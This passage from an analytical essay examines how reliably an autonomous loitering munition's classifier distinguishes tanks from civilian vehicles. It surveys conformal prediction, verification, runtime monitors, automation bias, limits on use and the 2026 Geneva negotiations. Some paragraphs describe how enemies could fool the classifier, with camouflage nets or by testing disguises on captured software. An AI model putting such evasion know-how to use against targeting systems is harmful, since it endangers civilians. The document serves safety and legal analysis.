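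Developers can fix part of this by calibrating on civilian vehicles alone. The munition can strike a truck only if the set omits "truck", so ε then directly limits the false-flag rate, which is the number a commander needs. For the busy road's limit of 1 in 5,000, the formula requires at least 4,999 civilian vehicles, far fewer than the 15,000 that the testers needed.

But the saving is illusory, because the formula's guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 4,999 vehicles, the cut-off is the worst result among them, and there is about a 37% chance (0.9998⁴⁹⁹⁹) that the prediction sets omit the correct label for more than 1 civilian vehicle in 5,000. Reducing that chance to 5% again takes about 15,000 vehicles. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), a paper on making the method more stable, warns that real coverage can fall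 below the nominal level, and that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups or under distribution shift.

An enemy can break the exchangeability assumption deliberately. Suppose enemy soldiers hang camouflage nets over abandoned farm trucks to draw fire. Over the calibration roads, 99% of trucks scored at least 0.15 for "truck". With nets, most might score 0.03. The cut-off is still 0.15, so "truck" drops out of the set, "armoured vehicle" remains, and the munition attacks. The 99% guarantee no longer applies, and the mathematics places no other limit on the error rate for trucks with nets. If a farmer drives one of them home, the error could kill someone.

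Milder shifts also reduce coverage. In a synthetic example in *CLEAR* (2025), a conformal method aimed for 90% coverage but achieved 70% or less for inputs toward the edge of the data. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, restored some of the lost coverage on standard sets of small images, but their method produced larger label sets. With larger sets, the munition would attack fewer tanks. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrated on images they had tampered with, and kept coverage close to its target across a range of attack strengths. Both methods need some limit on how far the images can change, and an enemy disguising tanks with nets and paint need not stay within that limit.

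### Recognising the unfamiliar

If unfamiliar images cause the problem, the munition's software could try to detect them and hold fire. A low highest raw number sometimes indicates an unfamiliar image. In the earlier example, the harvester's highest was 4, while the tank's was 12. Another method takes the values the network computes for a new image just before it assigns labels and compares them with the values for the training images. If the new image's values are too far from those of even the closest training images, the software treats it as unfamiliar.

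Developers set the distance so that the detector wrongly flags, for example, 1% of familiar images. They cannot fix in advance what share of unfamiliar images it will catch, because they have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, similarly notes that methods for rejecting unknown objects have difficulty covering the very large range of possible unknowns.

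*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested the distance method on radar images of military vehicles, using four trained instances of a network. In one set of 1,345 images, the detector flagged between about 45% and about 94% as unfamiliar, depending on the instance, even though the networks classified these images very well on average. A munition with the strictest detector would have needlessly passed up nearly all of its targets, and a reviewer couldn't have told which detector was right. "Unfamiliar" means far away according to the network's own calculations, which may not match what a person would find strange or what the network misclassifies.

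Adding training data for some vehicles can make a network worse at recognizing others. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* describes an experiment with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from several heights. When no type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network correctly identified 22.4% of the vehicles. When researchers added images at that angle for most types but not for a few, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network mostly misidentified them as types with added images. An army that collects thousands of new pictures of tanks from above, but none of harvesters, could therefore make harvesters less safe.

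### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification aims to prove that a network has some property for every input in a defined set, instead of testing a sample of inputs. Usually the property is that small changes to one picture don't change how the network classifies it. For example, if every pixel in a photograph of a truck can become brighter or darker by up to 2 steps out of 255, the verifier must show that no combination of these changes turns the label "truck" into "armoured vehicle".

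The verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that the changes could produce. Suppose the raw number for "truck" must end up between 5.1 and 6.0, and the one for "armoured vehicle" between 2.0 and 3.5. The ranges don't overlap, so the proof is complete. If they overlap, the verifier divides the set of pictures into smaller sets and tries again on each, until it proves the property, finds a picture that violates it or runs out of time.

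Progress on verifying neural networks is steady. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams submitted tools. The 2026 problems included an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of its tasks changed only a single pixel. They also included a version of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, that used a much smaller internal network and images only 52 pixels wide.

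Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained for provable robustness with some of the best current methods. On a standard test with ten kinds of object, one of them labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 steps would not alter the correct label. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. This second network mislabels more than four in ten ordinary pictures, which makes it too inaccurate to use over a farm road, even if many of its answers can be proved robust.

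Mud on a truck changes pixels by far more than 8 steps, and nobody can write down the set of all pictures of harvesters. Some researchers have tried to verify networks against more natural changes. One problem in the 2026 competition involved moving the camera, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another used a second network to generate distorted images of handwritten digits, so any proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

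Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools that the competition scored gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would address most of these problems.

Verification works well for networks with few inputs, each with a definite meaning. One of the competition's long-standing test problems is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs, all describing the aircraft's situation. Engineers could verify a network that steers the munition in the same way, but they would find it much harder to verify the network that recognizes tanks.

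### A simple guard over a learned component

Engineers may not need to verify the network that steers the weapon. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture as combining a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers can check, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when danger approaches. *GURU* (2026) cites the architecture's use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

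The monitor could check the munition's position. At 40 metres a second, with five seconds needed to switch over and turn, the simple controller must take charge at least 200 metres inside the boundary. The learned controller can then operate freely in about 85% of the five-kilometre square, or 92% if engineers could prove that two and a half seconds were enough. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) worked on this limitation for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They let the monitor choose among several safe controllers as conditions changed, to give the untrusted controller more room. The robots' control system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

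The guarantee is about as strong as engineers can give, provided that the sensors work, the engineers' model of the flight is right and the switch happens in time. Under those conditions, the munition will stay inside the square even if a situation nobody foresaw makes the learned controller do something bizarre, because the monitor checks only position and speed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such monitors as a practical complement while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

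But a monitor needs a simple condition to check, and whether a vehicle is a grain truck is not simple. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work on such monitors has focused on the vehicle's safety, such as avoiding collisions, and not on whether a command serves the wider mission. A munition could fly correctly and stay inside its assigned area but still hit the wrong vehicle.

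Engineers could add a second classifier and require both to agree. If each mistakes one truck in 100 for a tank, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one truck in 10,000. But if mud causes errors in both, so that the second is wrong about half of the trucks that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong about one truck in 200. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns about this weakness in duplicated learned components and recommends combining different methods or kinds of sensor. A thermal camera and a laser that measures a vehicle's length would probably share fewer mistakes than two networks trained on the same photographs.

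The second component could also be used only to veto strikes. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, Australian software that helps human operators by identifying people and objects they may not target. A weapon could use similar software to block strikes on them. This is attractive because a false alarm lets an enemy tank escape but never causes an extra strike. The danger is that developers come to rely on the veto and lower the main classifier's threshold to catch more tanks.

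### Are more capable models more predictable?

Broader training gives some reason to hope that models will soon be good enough to make most of these precautions unnecessary, because it should prevent some of the mistakes that nobody anticipated. A classifier with four labels, none of them "harvester", cannot identify a harvester, whereas the many ordinary photographs used to train a large model probably include thousands of harvesters.

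In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detector on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway, none of which had been used to train them. Larger models did better, but even the best only approached an average precision of about 30%, and all of them performed poorly on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground. The researchers concluded that developers still need military training data. They also merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors could distinguish between them.

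More general models also have trouble with unusual images. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled 40,000 examples to test models that combine vision and language, and found that performance dropped notably even with common kinds of objects.

A network can score high in familiar conditions and much lower in new ones. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* compared an ordinary network with one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1% on the old military benchmark. When the researcher blanked out the vehicles, the pretrained network scored 79.2% and the ordinary one 73.3%, so pretraining had made the network rely more on the background. On the newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the ordinary network scored 96.8% in the kinds of scene it had trained on but 22.8% in new ones, where the pretrained network scored 16.8%. Other researchers found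 that the pretrained network did better in new scenes, but neither network scored above 20% in their tests.

A system can become more capable and less predictable at the same time. In the verification competition's table of specially trained networks, widening one network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but lowered the share of pictures with a proof from 66.0% to 60.3% and more than doubled the share on which the verifier ran out of time. The effect was small or absent for the other networks. Rarer errors also take more trials to measure, so although the better weapon is much safer for the people on the road, its remaining mistakes are harder to find. A commander who has seen it succeed a thousand times may stop expecting them.

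### Measuring whether a machine behaves ethically

The techniques discussed so far aim at correct identification. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is also trying to measure whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms, through a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or software for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

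Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme and compares its goal to technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have long used to rate an invention's maturity. The relevant values are those that guide military personnel in operations, and DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. This is narrower than ethics as civilians might understand it, since a commander's intent may itself be unethical.

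The most concrete result so far comes from a team that includes Kitware, one of the seven contractors, and Duality AI, which supplies the simulator (Duality AI, 2025). In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) broke five Pentagon principles, such as "responsible" and "reliable", into 135 things a computer can observe in a simulation. They then had a simulated drone search for military objects, such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups with civilians nearby.

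The drone was good at telling bystanders from adversaries and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have held off, even in the easier set-ups. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this failure, because the drone had recognised the bystanders. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

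The scoring method is less convincing. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a run's score is the difficulty of the easiest test that the drone passed. In the paper's example, a drone passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. In a second run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure drops from 100% to 66%, so the failure still shows, but an official who looked only at the scores would prefer the run with the failure. And the sample table for recognising vehicles bases "ethical difficulty" on rain, fog, altitude and time of day, which mostly make vehicles harder to see.

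Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), a University of New South Wales team with Pentagon funding, studied how to weigh one value against another in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They compared two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first scored 15 for protecting one's own force and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, the first scenario scored higher overall, at 9.94 to 8.92. Another method, which took account of a human expert's expectations, produced weights of 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario then scored higher, at 9.86 to 4.77.

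The ranking changes when the weight on force protection passes about 0.46, so the choice of weight can determine the result. Akay and colleagues derive the weights largely from how much each value varies across simulations. They reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, comparing them does little to help the commander choose, so they should count for less. That makes some sense for choosing between equally deadly options, but not for deciding whether to attack at all. Yet Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could use their method to make that decision. They also acknowledge assuming that good measures of the values already exist.

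Similar work is under way on decision-making software. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests language models on 136 military scenarios, some involving human shields, cultural sites or proportionality. An earlier DARPA programme, In the Moment, began with medical triage. Defense Daily's *DARPA Selects Performers For Trustworthy ‘In The Moment’ Algorithms* says the programme dealt with decisions that have no right answer and on which decision-makers disagree. A benchmark can measure how often software agrees with a particular group of experts on such decisions, but if the experts disagree with one another, somebody still has to choose whose answers count as correct.

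### Which problems would remain?

Better technology will probably keep reducing ordinary misidentification, especially when the light is poor or the vehicle is rare. Simple monitors can already keep a munition inside its assigned area regardless of what its learned software does. These are large gains, and an army that could get them cheaply but chose not to would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula.

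Adaptive enemies are a harder problem, because they have access to much of the same technology. If they capture a munition intact and extract its software, they can test thousands of disguises on it overnight. A munition that holds fire when it is uncertain also gives them a new defence, since they can make it fly past a tank by making the tank look odd, without having to make it look like something else. This doesn't harm civilians at first, but an army whose munitions keep returning without a strike will be tempted to lower the firing threshold again.

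Some facts do not appear in a camera image. When a rescue service borrows old armoured carriers, a better camera only helps the munition classify them as armoured carriers more reliably, without showing that they are being used for rescue.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) objects to the whole search for technical compliance, arguing that people should worry less about how to make instruments of violence comply with the law and more about whether today's choices are leading to a more violent future. A safer munition could lead to more violence if it made governments more willing to fight. But this is an argument about whether to have such weapons. The truck drivers are still better off with a good classifier overhead than a bad one.

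Proportionality would remain a problem even for a classifier that never made a mistake. Suppose it correctly identifies a tank beside a farmhouse, and a second program correctly estimates that a strike would kill three people in the house. Whether the attack is excessive depends on the military value of destroying the tank at that moment, which may have changed since launch, and on how much weight to give the three deaths. More training images would not determine that weight. Unless a person makes the judgment at the time, the munition can only apply a rule its commander or developers set beforehand, such as never striking within 100 metres of a house.

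## Can limits on use make up for what cannot be predicted?

Limits on use, such as a rule against striking within 100 metres of a house, reduce the number of civilians exposed to a classifier's mistakes or the damage each mistake can do. They do not make the classifier more accurate, but some of them work even when nobody knows its error rate.

The most dependable limits are those the learned software cannot affect. The munition over the farm road has one warhead and enough fuel for an hour, and a simple monitor can keep it inside its five-kilometre square. Even if its classifier treated every vehicle as a tank, the munition would destroy at most one vehicle, within a known area and hour.

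### Where and for how long

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of trucks that pass under the munition. If *n* trucks pass and each has a chance *p* of being struck, the chance of striking at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses the two error rates from the dry summer and the wet autumn as values of *p*. It assumes that forty trucks an hour cross the square and that all but two of them stay on the main road.

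| Limits on the search | Trucks exposed, on average | Chance of a strike at 2 errors in 1,000 | Chance of a strike at 50 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square, one hour | 40 | 8% | 87% |
| Whole square, ten minutes | 7 | 1.4% | 30% |
| Main road excluded, one hour | 2 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Main road excluded, ten minutes | 0.3 | under 0.1% | about 2% |

Tight limits make it matter much less that a commander doesn't know which error rate applies to the classifier. The risk could be anywhere from 8% to 87% with the loosest limits, but is at most about 2% with the tightest.

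The military disadvantage is considerable, because tanks use roads too. An enemy who realizes the munition ignores the main road can drive along it safely. The commander could cover the road with a human-operated drone, if one is available and the enemy isn't jamming its signal.

A shorter search also gives the munition less time to find a tank. Sending six munitions for ten minutes each would make up for that, but it would expose as many trucks as a single one-hour search unless somebody checked the road before each launch. A time limit therefore protects civilians mainly by forcing people to check the road again.

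How far out the commander must watch depends on how fast civilians can arrive. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in ten minutes. To be sure that no truck will enter the square during a ten-minute search, the commander would need to watch the roads for ten kilometres beyond it in every direction, an area about 25 kilometres across. An hour-long search would require watching an area about 125 kilometres across, which few armies could do for one munition.

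Limits can also work against each other. If only four trucks an hour use the road at night, a night launch exposes a tenth as many drivers as a day launch. But if the developers tested the classifier only in daylight, its error rate in the dark could be more than ten times its daylight rate, and a night launch would then hit more drivers by mistake, on average, than a day launch. The commander has to choose an hour when traffic is light and conditions are within the weapon's operating envelope.

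### What it may strike, and how often

Restricting the munition to armoured vehicles rules out targets whose status a camera cannot show, such as a bus that carried soldiers this morning. But it also excludes civilian trucks that the enemy uses to haul shells, which may be lawful targets. The restriction is only as reliable as the classifier that applies it. If the classifier gives a harvester a score of 0.92 for armour, the software will treat the harvester as an armoured vehicle.

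Developers could make the restriction more reliable by requiring a second signal. If the munition attacked only vehicles that were also transmitting on a military radar frequency, hardly any farm vehicle could trigger it, whatever it looked like. But the munition would then be useful against air-defence vehicles and not against ordinary tanks, so an army that wants to stop tanks would refuse this requirement.

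The single warhead limits the damage from one launch, but not from a hundred. Every copy of the munition runs the same software, so an unanticipated fault will affect them all. Suppose that during harvest every munition launched hits something, and half of them hit harvesters. An army that launched a hundred at once would destroy about fifty harvesters. If it launched ten, examined the results and stopped, it would destroy about five. But the pause could let an enemy column through, and examining the results requires each munition to send back its last picture, which jamming may prevent.

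A ban on learning during use ensures that the munition over the road is running the version its developers tested, but it does not lower the error rate either. The ICRC (2026) warns that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature. The munition already has fixed weights, so the ban has little downside except that the munition will miss disguised tanks until the next update. To be effective, the ban would have to cover thresholds as well as weights, since two munitions that lower each other's thresholds in flight no longer behave as they did in trials.

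Deactivation can mean that a person sends a stop signal, or that the weapon shuts itself down when its time runs out or it leaves its area. Automatic shutdown is easier to guarantee because a stop signal needs a working radio link. An enemy can jam that link to defeat a munition that aborts its attack whenever it loses contact. If the munition continues without the link, a stop signal may not reach it when one is needed.

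A stop signal also works only if a person sees the mistake in time. A munition diving at 40 metres a second from a kilometre away takes 25 seconds to hit. That is enough time to recognise that the target is a grain truck and send the signal, if someone is watching the video feed and is willing to override the weapon.

### A person watching

Armies have tried to make up for weapons' unpredictability by limiting how they are used. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies approaching objects by how they fly. Its crew can approve each shot or let the system fire by itself. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries under human supervision shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

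On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world. The crew had been trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. The battery also lacked its own communications link to headquarters, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

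The second case is more troubling, because the army had tightened human control since the first. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in the book *Army of None* that after the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without a human decision. On 2 April, a battery detected what seemed to be a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it then fired without anyone ordering it to shoot, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

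The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently with success. Together with the two aircraft, that makes eleven targets, 18% of them friendly. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in range of about sixty batteries, so the error rate per aircraft seen was tiny. The Board said that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This training prepared them reasonably well for a barrage of missiles but poorly for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

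Experiments on automation bias support the suspicion that supervisors defer too readily. In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced showed more than 500 people a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the participant could change the answer. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

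If supervisors of the munition behaved the same way, they would catch few of its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor would recognise 90% of trucks from the picture alone, but defers to the software in 60% of those cases. The supervisor then stops only 36% of the mistaken attacks, and the error rate falls from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. Real supervisors might do better. Holbrook's participants were not soldiers and had only a fading memory of the picture, so it made some sense for them to trust a second opinion. Someone watching live video of a grain truck has much better grounds for trusting their own judgment.

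Training may help, but a little of it could backfire. In an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a supposed AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short briefing on how well the classifier performs could therefore make a wary supervisor more likely to trust it too much.

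Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that inserts pictures of guns into X-ray images of ordinary luggage, and managers record how many the screeners notice. An army could similarly insert recordings of trucks among the munition's proposed targets and measure how many the supervisor vetoes. Reviewers could then check the error rate of human supervision, whereas most proposals now assume that a person in the loop will notice errors. Such supervision requires one attentive person for each munition, or for very few of them, and a radio link that survives until impact.

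### What the Geneva text requires

In 2023, the expert group had already adopted by consensus a report listing ways to comply with the law of war, including limits on types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. The 2026 Geneva text builds on that list and is the closest thing states have to a jointly written standard of care.

Its prohibitions depend on whether people can foresee and contain a weapon's effects. Paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft banned using a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ICRC regarded this as putting the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war. On the last evening, Turkey's delegate listed paragraph 32 among those that used the word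 "must", so the ban probably survived in some form.

"Anticipated" could mean that the commander must foresee each strike, which would rule out the munition, or only the range of possible outcomes. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation defended the word during the talks, saying that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". If foreseeing the range is enough, limits on use can partly make up for what the commander cannot predict. The commander cannot say which vehicle the munition will strike, but can say that it will strike at most one, inside the square, within ten minutes, and that trucks are almost never there. If the area included the road and the search lasted an hour, the commander could predict much less.

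The text also requires control and human judgement. Presenting it to the United Nations meeting that prepared the Review Conference, the Chair said that it specifies how people exercise these and which measures support them. The measures remained contentious until the end. On 3 September the Chair split one of them in two so that its opening, which some delegations considered the crux, would stand alone. The Chair described the language as essentially that of the 2023 report, with clarifications "to make it operational". The next day, Turkey's delegate said that paragraph 36(d), as it then stood, did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. If that is right, the farm road mission could comply even if nobody watched it, because the commander sets the square, the hour and the class of target before launch.

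The adopted text omits the four most direct demands on the weapon itself, according to Human Rights Watch. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft had required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a system did and on whose decision, and explainability means being able to give the reasons for its output. Diplomats had argued about these terms all year. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, recorded a complaint in January that most of them were missing from the draft. They had returned by July and were still there on 3 September, when the Chair acknowledged, according to a United Nations transcript, that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms of the law of war or share an interpretation of them. The Chair added clarifications to try to keep them in the text. Human Rights Watch says that Russia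 and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

The objection to the words had some basis, because "predictable" has at least three meanings for a learned weapon and engineers use "explainable" differently from lawyers. In a United Nations transcript, another delegation offered a sensible solution, suggesting that a system need only be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment" and to keep its effects lawful. This wording at least gives the terms a purpose. The same delegation wanted the word "realistic" restored to a paragraph on testing, because realistic simulations give people grounds for confidence in a system.

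The Chair's summary still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. An earlier version of the paragraph called for ensuring an understanding. On 3 September the Chair changed this to ensuring that understanding is possible, because an understanding "is difficult to ensure". The change could matter a great deal for the munition over the farm road. Its error rate in wet autumn fields can be understood, since the developers could measure it by filming two hundred trucks. Under the weaker wording, a government might argue that this possibility is enough, even if the developers never film any trucks.

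Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues that nobody can adequately understand a system's effects unless the system is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On this stricter reading, the four requirements would still apply by implication. A government that wanted to take care could base its own rules on this reading, but it would be hard to hold a reluctant government to requirements that states had deliberately removed. The loss of traceability is probably the worst, because without records an outsider cannot check whether anyone took care.

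### What states dropped or refused

Earlier drafts by the Chair allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That restriction was gone by July. In August the ICRC asked states to restore it and to ban weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people, but states did neither.

Neither limit would have hindered the munition over the road, since it targets only armour. Both would have stopped Wood's armed drone, which recognises uniforms, from entering the enemy headquarters. In Wood's example the alternative is a bomb that kills everyone in the building, so several cleaners would die because of the ban. The ICRC in effect answers that such cases are rare. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of violations, because a soldier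 who is wounded, sick or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. It also expects police forces to acquire such weapons, and armed groups to modify and misuse them.

The ICRC seems right about ordinary combat. A tank remains a military objective whatever its crew intends, but a soldier can gain protection from attack in the second it takes to raise both hands, and limits on area or time do not address such sudden changes. Wood's example better supports allowing exceptions than having no rule. States could permit a few uses, such as inside a building that the attacker may lawfully destroy anyway, and prohibit the rest.

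The case against restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature is weaker. An army could still strike a civilian truck carrying shells, or a farmhouse with a command post inside, if a person picked out the target. The restriction would stop only a weapon that looks for such targets by itself. This would hinder an army in a fast campaign, when soldiers may lack the time to pick out each truck, but these are also the targets about which a camera provides the least information.

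Other deletions affected who has to take care. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and covers only the law of war instead of international law as a whole. On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing among other issues. The Chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers of such weapons to other countries, but it does not.

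### A standard that binds nobody yet

Several governments have made sure that the remaining text does not commit them to anything new. Turkey was the clearest. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said on 4 September that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey understands every "must" in the text to apply to a state only as far as that state's existing obligations do. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it does not consider itself bound by the Protocol's duty to review weapons. It added that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data, a reading that would limit what any foreign inspector could check.

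Russia went further at the September United Nations meeting, where its delegate said that human control is important for compliance but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. A standard of care on those terms would vary by country, and a government could satisfy it by describing whatever it already does. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. That may prove true of some, but it doesn't justify leaving the weapons' owners to measure the harm.

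The United States has its own review process, which is more detailed than anything in the Geneva text, but it prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. In 2025 it questioned whether the wording on human control went beyond existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria replied that the Protocol's rules on precautions already link control to predictability, and that new technology may require new concepts anyway. Austria added that states had created new rules for cluster munitions and that developing the law is their job.

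By November the question was whether to turn the text into a treaty. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states supported negotiations in September, including 70 members of the convention, which were entitled to vote. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported on 16 November, the day the Review Conference opened, that both countries looked set to resist. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and then refused the word "negotiate" in the final report. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

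The result is a mandate for the expert group covering 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will draft the instrument before deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to one. The Swiss view has some merit, since states have a common text to work from for the first time. But the governments that removed the four words can refuse to restore them, and can also refuse to make the final instrument binding.

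### Do words like "adequately" guide anyone?

A vague standard can still guide people once courts and regulators have spelled out what it requires. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers for well over a century, and drivers mostly know what it requires because of thousands of judgments, along with speed limits and inspection rules. "Adequately", a word that appears throughout the Geneva debate, has no such history for autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft required that effects could be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by people, but no court or agency was going to say how much was adequate.

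The two commanders who disagreed about launching with an error rate of two in a thousand could both cite such a phrase. One would say that the risk is known and therefore adequately anticipated, and the other that an 8% chance of killing a driver is not adequate control. The word "adequate" does usefully rule out launching without reading the trial report, but Article 57 already prohibits that.

Worked examples could supply some of the standard's missing content. UNIDIR (2026) notes that states have not agreed on prohibited uses or on shared measures to ensure compliance. It has published a compendium of scenarios to help them identify such measures. If governments stated publicly whether they would launch over the farm road, with what limits and on what evidence, their answers would begin to fill in the standard, as court judgments did for drivers. Governments may be reluctant, since an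 enemy would read the answers too. Invented scenarios reduce that problem, because a government can reveal how much risk it accepts without revealing where its own weapons fail.

Limits on use are easier to make precise than the demand for understanding. An inspector can check whether a munition had a time limit, a boundary and a way to shut down. But merely requiring such limits is weak, because a day-long search of a thousand square kilometres is also limited in area and duration. The text would need to tie the size of the limits to the quality of the evidence. For example, it could require a commander to choose an area and a time for which the risk would be acceptable even at the highest error rate that the trials have not ruled out. In the farm road example, this rule would push an army with poor autumn data toward the ten-minute search away from the road and let an army with good data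 search more widely.

This convention's amended protocol on mines, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, already sets a maximum failure rate for a safety mechanism. No more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise set a maximum failure rate for shutdown mechanisms, or cap how long a weapon may search before a person has to look again. Such limits are practical because engineers can test an off switch and a clock without knowing how a classifier will label every truck.

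## Who owes the care, and who answers when it fails?

A cap on search time protects people only if an engineer builds the timer, a tester checks it and someone enters the right limit before launch. At least five people or teams, most of whom never meet, need to take care with the munition over the farm road. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the 2026 Geneva text divides the work among them. Under a fair division, each would be responsible only for what they can know and change.

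| Who | What they can know | What they can control | What carelessness would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which vehicles the training images include, and which ones the network confuses | Training data, score threshold, shutdown mechanism | Building the munition for farmland without looking for pictures of farm machines |
| Tester | How often it attacked civilian vehicles, on which roads and in which months | Choice of roads and seasons, number of distinct scenes | Reporting 30,000 runs of 300 scenes as 30,000 independent trials |
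| Legal reviewer | What the trials support and what the law requires | Approval, refusal, conditions on use | Approving use in all seasons after seeing only summer trials |
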